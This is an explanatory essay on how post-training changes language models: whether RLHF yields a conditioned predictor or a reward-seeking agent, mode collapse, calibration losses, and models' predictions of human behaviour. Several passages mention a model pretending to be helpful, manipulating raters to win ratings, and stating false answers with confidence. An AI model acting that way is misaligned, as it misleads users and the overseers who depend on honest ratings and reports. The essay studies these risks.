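The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* covers whole sequences of states, which suits agents that act over many steps. It assumes that q can be any distribution over those sequences, which is true if the language model writes everything. If a person writes some of the words, p′ has the same fault as the planners that assumed good luck, because training the model can't make that person more helpful.

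### Kinder people or suppressed text

Even a perfect Bayesian update does not settle what the model has updated on. Suppose developers reward text with a positive tone. Positive text could be common because people are kind, or because someone suppresses unkind text. Both explanations fit the reward equally well, but they lead to different predictions about other text. Descriptions of strangers helping each other should become more common if people are kind, but may become rarer under censorship, which gives people less reason to trust each other.

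A toy model makes the problem concrete:

| World | Share of passages with a positive tone | Chance that a stranger helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 30% |
| Kinder people | 90% | 60% |
| Suppressed text | 90% | 10% |

Before training, the model gives the ordinary world a probability of 90% and each of the other two 5%. The developers then reward documents only if all twenty passages are positive, strongly enough to rule out all other documents. An ordinary world would produce such a document about once in a million tries, and either of the other worlds about 12% of the time. After training, the model gives the ordinary world a probability near zero and each of the other two about 50%. It assigns a 35% probability to a stranger helping.

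That figure is close to the correct 30%, but only by luck. If the model had initially assigned 8% to kinder people and 2% to suppressed text, the answer would be 50%. With those two numbers swapped, it would be 20%. The developers never chose between the two explanations, and adding more positive documents wouldn't help distinguish them because both worlds produce such documents equally often.

A user who conditions with a prompt can add an observation that distinguishes between the possible worlds, for example that the document comes from a country with a free press. A reward for tone contains no such information. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same difficulty about training a model to be helpful. Such training might amount to conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", or just "the following text is helpful", since all three can earn the same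 reward.

### The dispute over preference training

Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers like those people preferred in comparisons. Some researchers would rather keep the model as a predictor and condition it on good ratings. This works like the Decision Transformer, with ratings in place of returns, and it preserves variety among the good answers. The user can also ask for a rating that people regularly achieve instead of the highest possible, which leaves less room to exploit the raters' mistakes. But the model has to learn to predict answers of every quality, so it often performs worse.

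The best-known evidence on what post-training can do to a predictor comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, also by janus. It compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a post-trained relative. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to each successive word. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The bias remained when the prompt specified that the number came from a fair die.

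Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities a program uses to pick words, did not restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and 1.9 soon produced gibberish. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose one word has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical words share the remaining 0.01%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales. The sensible alternatives then rise to a combined 9% or so, but the nonsensical words rise to 63%.

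In janus's view, the post-trained model no longer represents the range of worlds that fit a prompt. It gives almost no probability to many continuations that are consistent, accurate and harmless. If a user conditions such a model on an observation, the reply may reflect a habit from training more than an inference about the world.

The essay first attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but a later correction says that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied output than base models. There is therefore stronger evidence that some forms of post-training cause collapse than that RLHF in particular does. However, other RLHF models did collapse. When OpenAI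 rewarded one too strongly for positive sentiment, its stories kept ending in wedding parties.

Defenders of preference training reply that the loss of variety is mostly intended. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, a good assistant says "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. This is a fair point about assistants, because a probability over possible replies differs from a probability that a claim is true. But it doesn't explain the loaded die, where the user asked for variety and did not get it. Standard preference training cannot reward variety across conversations, because it scores each reply on its own.

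These defenders also deny that predicting internet text is especially safe. Much post-training consists of predicting what people hired by a laboratory would write, and those people are at least as trustworthy as the people who write on the internet. A base model becomes useful only after someone conditions it, and conditioning on more ambitious premises, such as "a future AI wrote this", looks more dangerous than imitating hired writers. They worry instead about a model that chooses its replies for their effect on ratings, perhaps by manipulating the raters.

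Critics of preference training argue that a small change to some of a model's predictions can affect others. A model trained to predict polite conversations learns to predict a world like ours except that people are polite, and politeness is connected to many other things. The critics add that the original model learned from a vast amount of text, whereas preference training uses comparatively little data, so it may not generalise as well. Defenders ask for direct evidence that such side effects lead to catastrophe, and so far the critics have mostly offered examples of odd behaviour. The critics have a stronger case about accuracy, because some kinds of post-training damage the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models.

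### When a trained model still counts as a predictor

The central question is whether RLHF produces a predictive model with a particular condition built in or an agent that pursues reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and consider it plausible but uncertain.

Training a language model on reward could fail to produce a conditioned predictor in two ways. First, a base model must be able to represent how people plan in order to predict them, and training for a narrow task could turn that machinery to the model's own planning and discard the rest. Second, the condition might be complicated. A prompt supplies its condition from outside, but a reward-trained model has to store it, so an agent with a simple aim that works out what earns reward might be simpler to build than a predictor with a complicated condition. Mixing ordinary text prediction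 into the training, or penalising departures from the original model, should make the first failure less likely.

The formula for p′ suggests a partial test, because exact conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two texts that earn the same reward. No number between 0 and 100 is a more helpful or honest report of a fair die roll than any other, so a conditioned predictor should have kept davinci's fairly even spread. The preference for 97 therefore counts against the hypothesis for text-davinci-002, unless its training happened to reward that number. But the model still gave a fairly even spread when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, so training had preserved some of the base model's predictions.

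If the hypothesis is false, a developer can't make a model safe by choosing a better condition, because the model may no longer predict any particular world. If it is true, a developer who wanted an assistant with good values may instead have built a predictor of such an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues advise against training such a model to act as an AI, because it would then predict what an AI that might not be safe would write.

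## Language model confidence before and after post-training

Researchers can test a language model's calibration before and after post-training by asking it questions with known answers. They can measure its confidence by reading the probability it gives to the words of an answer, asking it to state a percentage, or repeating the question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

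### Early results on multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, using the probability the model gave to each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on most tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration usually improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, both accuracy and calibration fell, because even the largest model chose it too rarely.

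Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model that Anthropic had post-trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. In a choice between two options, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. A higher temperature mainly promoted nonsensical words in the earlier toy example, but it can't do so when the only options are a few letters. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, post-training seems mostly to have exaggerated the model's confidence by a similar amount everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

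The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the caption of the second diagram. Post-training also made GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA, although OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from that test. A model can therefore give better answers after post-training and still have less reliable confidence. The diagrams do not show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

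### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions that people ask a chatbot aren't multiple choice. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues instead ask each question 50 times and group the replies by meaning. For mathematics, a program can often extract the final number, and for other questions a second language model groups the replies. They take the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

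Their theorem, that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment lowers its loss, explains why training on text might calibrate this kind of confidence. Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group has a share c of the model's probability, and the correct answer falls in that group a share a of the time. Now multiply the probability of every reply in the group by e^τ and rescale. The average log loss changes by

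ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

This expression is convex in τ, and at τ = 0 its value is zero and its slope is c − a. If c equals a, no value of τ can lower the loss. If c differs from a, a small enough τ with the opposite sign to c − a lowers it. In the earlier example, with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best adjustment multiplies the group's odds by 9/14, which lowers the confidence to 60%.

Reward training multiplies probabilities in the same way, but by a factor that depends on the reward, so it can make a calibrated model overconfident or underconfident.

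To conclude from the theorem that real base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that training on text removes any error that is easy to correct. They also argue that a correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it is likely to give. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, the models whose answers were easier for the add-ons to predict were also better calibrated.

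The main experiment covers more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The four question sets are GSM8K (school-level word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. Instruct models, the post-trained versions, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

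Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of a Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and that second version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was badly miscalibrated. Example replies contain many norms about how an assistant should behave, but fine-tuning on them uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, whereas DPO's loss is not. In this family of models, at least, the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the presence of norms.

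### Step-by-step reasoning

Base models also lost calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions, although they were calibrated when they answered immediately. These models had not been through post-training, so a normative constraint can't fully explain miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it, so training on text can't easily correct its confidence.

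The error in these cases was underconfidence. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The model's confidence in the most common answer is 60%, which is too low if the most common answer to such questions is nearly always right. This matters to a user who collects many attempts and takes the most common answer. For a user who takes a single attempt, 60% is correct, because that attempt will be right about 60% of the time.

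Instruct models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so reasoning doesn't simply cancel the overconfidence from post-training.

### Rewards for sounding confident

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models fine-tuned only on examples gave a range of ratings, while versions trained on preferences gave mostly high ones. To find out why, the researchers attached high ratings (7 to 10) and low ratings (0 to 3) to identical answers and scored them with the reward models. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings, even when the answers were bad.

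*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this kind of bias to human raters, who often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones. Leng and colleagues tested reward models rather than people, so their experiment doesn't confirm that explanation. They note that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence ratings, so the models have probably generalised from a preference for confident wording.

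### Tests that give no credit for doubt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that grade this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

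Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeating the question exposed the uncertainty, but a user who asked once would have seen only a confident date.

Better grading would not remove all such errors, because some begin in the base model. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Such a model can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over many dates, and calibration lets a user detect these guesses even though it doesn't prevent them.

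### Rewards for right answers

Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct answers. This reward depends entirely on evidence, but it can still cause overconfidence. Suppose answer A is right for 60% of questions of a certain type, answer B is right for the other 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. A calibrated model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 52% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it always answered A, so training can push its probability of answering A above 60%.

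The average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so with β = 0.1 the reweighting formula implies that training should raise the probability of A from 60% to about 92%. The model is then right on 58% of its attempts, but someone who reads its word probabilities as confidence will overestimate the chance that A is correct by 32 percentage points. This happens because a right-or-wrong reward favours the most likely answer and does not reward the model for preserving the odds.

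Such a reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so a model that states 99% confidence in a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that states 55%.

### The chat format

Instruct models normally see a conversation between a user and an assistant, while base models see plain text. The format itself might therefore cause some of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on MMLU with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran each instruct model both with and without the chat format. These are the averages over the six models:

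| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruct model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruct model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training accounts for most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format adds a little. The increase varies widely between models. The base versions of the larger Llama model and the smaller Gemma model both had errors of about 0.06, but in the chat format the error was 0.109 for Llama and 0.421 for Gemma. In all six cases the instruct model was more accurate than the base model but had a worse Brier score.

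Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the instruct models an answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, even though the wording was identical. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the model gave a percentage and 27 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

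### Norms and other objectives

Of these causes, only the preference for confident wording is clearly a normative constraint, because it concerns how an answer ought to sound. Giving "I don't know" zero points is a borderline case, because it works like a rule against admitting doubt, though test designers may only want to count right answers. A right-or-wrong reward is a different objective from prediction rather than a norm. The chat format is neither a norm nor an objective. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment measures its effect but doesn't establish where the extra confidence comes from.

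The remedy for overconfidence depends on its cause. If raters stopped rewarding confident wording, that would remove one source, but a model trained only to solve mathematics problems correctly could still be overconfident. Researchers have not measured how much each cause contributes. Comparing base and instruct models shows only the combined effect of everything developers did in post-training.

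### Adjusting the temperature

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to repair calibration. Developers choose the temperature that minimises log loss on questions with known answers and apply it to all the model's probabilities. Accuracy stays the same because the most likely answer remains the most likely. But a temperature suited to one kind of question may not suit another.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in four preference-trained models. The table gives expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions. "Other data" means the repair used a general set of instructions and replies instead of multiple-choice questions.

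| | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature, similar questions | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature, other data | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, other data | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| Jin and colleagues' method, other data | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked well on all four models with similar questions, but with other data it made two of them worse. Developers therefore can't count on the favourable result that Kadavath and colleagues got with a single temperature of 2.5, especially for a chatbot that has to answer all kinds of questions.

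### Further fine-tuning

Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model again with an objective that includes calibration. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it improved Mistral's calibration considerably and Llama's slightly, but worsened Vicuna's and OLMo's. When they used multiple-choice questions for the training, Llama became more accurate, but calibration error stayed near 0.24 on all four models. Several of the researchers had helped develop the method, so they knew how to run it, but they were comparing it with their own newer method.

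The newer method fine-tunes the model on correct answers while choosing temperature-like settings that spread out its probabilities as much as possible. This improves calibration only because these models start out overconfident, so lowering their confidence usually brings it closer to their accuracy. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% with this method, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

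### Asking for a number

Users who can't see a model's word probabilities can ask it for a percentage confidence instead. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated percentages were much better calibrated than its word probabilities, even after temperature scaling. The pattern was similar for ChatGPT.

The newer results are less encouraging. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six instruct models for percentages in the chat format, the average calibration error was 0.61, against 0.39 for the base models. The test is hard because they asked about all four options in turn, so the models had to rate answers they would not have chosen. Even so, the stated percentages were much worse calibrated than the same models' word probabilities.

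Presenting the answer as the user's instead of the model's own lowered the error of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average. Anyone can use this method, and it requires no training. It reduces the extra confidence that models give their own answers but does not change the other effects of post-training.

### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues' main fix retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on the reward model's scores to tell which answers are good.

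They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its score. If r is the score for the answer without its confidence rating, m is the running average of such scores and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average has 0.8 added to its reward, and an answer one point below average has 0.8 subtracted. This adjustment also lowered calibration error in the paper's tests. But it is linear in the stated confidence, so stating either 0% or 100% always gives the highest expected reward. Like the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, it is not a proper scoring rule.

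Developers can fix this by including a Brier term. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence q. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

c − [c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q²].

The best choice of q is c, which gives an expected reward of c². The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence and, because c² rises with c, by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

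Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With log loss as the penalty, a model whose best answer had a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.3 on average, but it could earn zero by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

A Brier term is the most direct way to restore calibration because it makes calibration part of the training objective. However, it requires questions with known answers, and it rewards only the confidence the model states, so the probabilities the model assigns to words can remain overconfident.

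van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, avoid the need for known answers by rewarding reasoning that leads the model to a confident answer. This might be expected to make overconfidence worse, but on a set of school science questions it cut the calibration error of a small Gemma model from 16.1% to 5.1%. A version that used DPO raised the error to 18.8%, and on GSM8K the method made little difference. It is too unreliable to replace a reward based on right answers.

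Trained confidence may also fail on new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When they trained it only on trivia, its predictions about whether it would correctly guess the last word of a passage had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on several kinds of tasks, including that one, lowered the score to 0.108. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder version of the problem in GPT-4.1 mini, whose stated confidence on exam questions improved less after training on trivia than after training on exam questions.

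### Current models

Developers now publish little about calibration. As an illustration rather than a complete survey, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. Most of the tests already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence to measure calibration. These tests would still not show how well the models predict people's choices or future events.

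Kalai and colleagues propose grading the main tests so that a confident error loses more points than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one gained one, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This would discourage wild guesses, but a test that records only whether the model answered can't show whether it was 80% or 99% confident.

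The available figures for commercial models show that they are still miscalibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the stated confidence of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on tasks such as rating the emotional tone of a text. On one of these tasks, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.624. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.351. This method can move a confidence of 77% towards 50% but never below, which is not enough if the model is usually wrong. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences up or down, lowered the error to 0.005 after being fitted to 1,000 labelled examples.

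GPT-5 mini's corrected confidence was calibrated but gave users almost no help telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.130. The figures are consistent with a model that is right about 15% of the time, and such a model would score about 0.13 by stating 15% confidence for every answer.

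## Language models as predictors of human behaviour

Questions about what people will do usually have no single right answer. If 60% of voters support a new tax, a model that predicts how a voter will answer should give "yes" a probability of 60%. A model that gives "yes" 99% has the most common answer right but greatly overestimates support for the tax. Post-training makes many models overconfident about facts, and it can have a similar effect on their predictions of human behaviour.

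Researchers want language models to stand in for people because surveys and experiments are slow and expensive. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) suggests using simulated respondents to pilot a questionnaire, find groups that the real survey should sample more heavily, and test the analysis before any data arrive. Other researchers simulate whole experiments to decide which ones are worth running.

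### How people should choose and how they do choose

A normative theory describes how people should choose, and a descriptive theory describes how they do. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $11. The gamble is worth $5.50 on average, so under a normative theory of maximising expected value, people should take it. Many people would take the $5 anyway, so someone who used the theory as a forecast would wrongly predict that everybody gambles.

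Norms can also be moral. Most people would agree that negotiators should make fair offers and tell the truth, but real negotiators bluff and sometimes reject a profitable deal to punish the other side. Preference training rewards a model for replies that raters approve of, so it could push the model's predictions towards approved behaviour.

### Predicting moves in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair consists of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four families of games:

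- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value every round. The person accepts or rejects each offer.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, even if the product is bad.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals. The person can accept, reject or walk away to trade with someone else for no gain.
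- In the repeated matrix games, the person plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and history of the game so far, followed by the start of a line recording the decision. They then read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words. If "accept" had 54% and "reject" 36%, they rescaled these to 60% and 40%. They then computed the correlation between the rescaled probability of "accept" and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. They judged the model with the higher correlation to be the better predictor.

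| Game family | Human decisions | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The differences were often large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the aligned version's had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

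The main test gave aligned models their usual chat format and base models plain text, but this difference does not explain the result. Base models still won 5.0 times as often as aligned models when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format, which base models had never been trained on.

Shapira and colleagues also varied the prompt wording in bargaining and negotiation. Base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt told the model to predict a participant's decision, which should make an aligned model less likely to treat the prompt as a request to play well. They won 100 of 106 when the prompt described a selfish player. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable data, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Four other wordings didn't produce enough, mostly because base models stopped giving much probability to the words for the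 possible decisions.

### What the win counts leave out

The result shows that base models are better at predicting which offers people will accept. But correlation, like the AUROC, does not measure calibration, so people may not accept 70% of the offers to which a base model assigns a 70% probability of acceptance.

The researchers also excluded a pair of models from a game family if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. With no filters, base models won 380 to 100, which is still a clear lead but proportionally much smaller than 213 to 22. The evidence is weakest for persuasion games, where only 36 of the 120 pairs passed the filters. Under some looser filters, the lead in these games was small enough to be due to chance, for example 40 to 28.

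The comparisons are not independent, because some pairs share a model and 32 pairs come from the Qwen family alone. The paper's very small p-values therefore overstate the certainty. But base models won more often in all 23 families, which makes it unlikely that one developer's methods produced the result.

All the human players faced AI opponents. In the first three game families they saw only a name such as Alice, and in the matrix games they knew that the opponent might be an AI. People may respond differently to offers and arguments from other people. Shapira and colleagues also could not test closed commercial models, because their base versions are unavailable.

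### Where aligned models predict better

The result reverses when people decide only once. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and aligned models on about 93,000 human decisions in 2,416 one-shot matrix games. The aligned model predicted the decisions better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. Aligned models also won more often in each of the twelve types of game, including one-shot versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

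Aligned models also usually predicted people's choices between two lotteries better than base models did. There were 1,001 questions, such as "$10 with 60% or $2 otherwise" against "$7 with 80% or $1 otherwise", and about 30 people had answered each. Of 90 pairs, each with one aligned and one base model, the aligned model predicted better in 62 and the base model in 28.

Something similar happens within the repeated games. Aligned models won more comparisons in the first round, before the players had any history together, and lost heavily afterwards:

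| Game family | First round: base won / aligned won | Later rounds: base won / aligned won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 / 61 | 82 / 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 / 39 | 56 / 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 / 30 | 31 / 8 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion could easily be due to chance, but the lead in bargaining is unlikely to be. This comparison matters because the players and rules stay the same throughout. The one-shot games and lotteries come from other datasets, so they differ from the repeated games in more than the number of rounds.

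The reversal also rules out one simple explanation of the main result, that post-training just damaged the models. If it had, aligned models should have done worse everywhere.

### A bias towards approved behaviour

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a normative bias. Raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate replies, so training raises the probability that models assign to such behaviour. This makes their predictions more accurate where people follow the norm and less accurate where they don't. Players in a single-round game have no one to punish and no reputation to protect, but over several rounds they retaliate, return favours and test how far they can push, which can lead them away from the norm.

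Under the reweighting formula, the same reward can make a prediction more or less accurate. Suppose approved behaviour earns one more unit of reward than the alternative and β = 1, so training multiplies its predicted odds by e. If 90% of people behave as approved and the base model predicts 75%, training raises the prediction to 89%, which is almost right. If half of people behave as approved and the base model correctly predicts 50%, training raises the prediction to 73%.

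But this can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform push would keep the decisions in the same order and so should not turn a correlation of 0.39 into −0.27. The push must vary with the situation. It might be strongest after an insulting offer, for example, when people are most likely to refuse and raters are most likely to favour a conciliatory reply.

Shapira and colleagues draw their evidence from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Across the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation for models' predictions was 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models, so alignment training moved predictions towards the equilibrium.

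But the textbook answer and the approved answer can differ. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters who value cooperation would presumably not reward. Aligned models won 57 to 14 on one-shot games too, possibly because these games are common in economics textbooks and post-training reinforces textbook answers, as Shapira and colleagues also suggest. The study did not measure how much people approve of each move, so it is stronger evidence for a shift towards some norm than for a shift towards approved behaviour in particular.

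### Predicting people who are too rational

Aligned models can also overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that had the higher expected value, while GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

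The study shows why correlation alone can mislead. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 70B's correlation with human choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.114 to 0.163. With reasoning, models gave the same answer every time, so each prediction was effectively 0% or 100%. A gamble that 65% of people take is then predicted to be one that everybody takes. Aligned models could similarly win Shapira and colleagues' lottery comparison while giving probabilities that are much too extreme.

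Liu and colleagues did not test base models, so they can't say whether post-training causes the problem. They suggest that some of it may come from the original training text, because editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles.

People, like language models, overestimate how rational others are. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed models and people what someone had chosen from several sets of sweets, and asked them to judge how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. People make such judgements almost as if others were perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's judgements correlated with theirs at up to 0.97. A rater may therefore find an overly rational simulated person convincing. Liu and colleagues recommend training one model to meet people's expectations and another to imitate their behaviour.

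More capable models err in this direction only on some tasks. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs.

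### Opinion surveys

The evidence on opinions goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models. It compared the probability the models gave each answer with how often the American public, and 60 groups within it, chose that answer. The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match, and it penalises a model less for choosing a neighbouring answer than one at the other end of the scale.

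OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, matched the public less well than the older base model davinci. Its similarity to very conservative people was 0.661, against 0.772 for davinci, and its similarity to liberals was 0.721, against 0.774. It was a worse match even for liberals, although its most likely answers tended to be theirs. Liberals' answers vary more than the model's, which on most questions put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden.

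Telling a model which group to imitate helped only modestly. Post-training didn't always lower scores much. A tuned model from AI21 Labs scored almost the same as its base version (0.804 versus 0.810 for moderates).

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict people's answers in 20 datasets on opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other behaviour. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities match people's answers exactly, and 0 means they are no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Large post-trained models beat their base versions overall. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 27.6 after post-training and 13.3 before.

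The benefit of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everybody gives the same answer and 1 means the answers are spread evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which base models did better.

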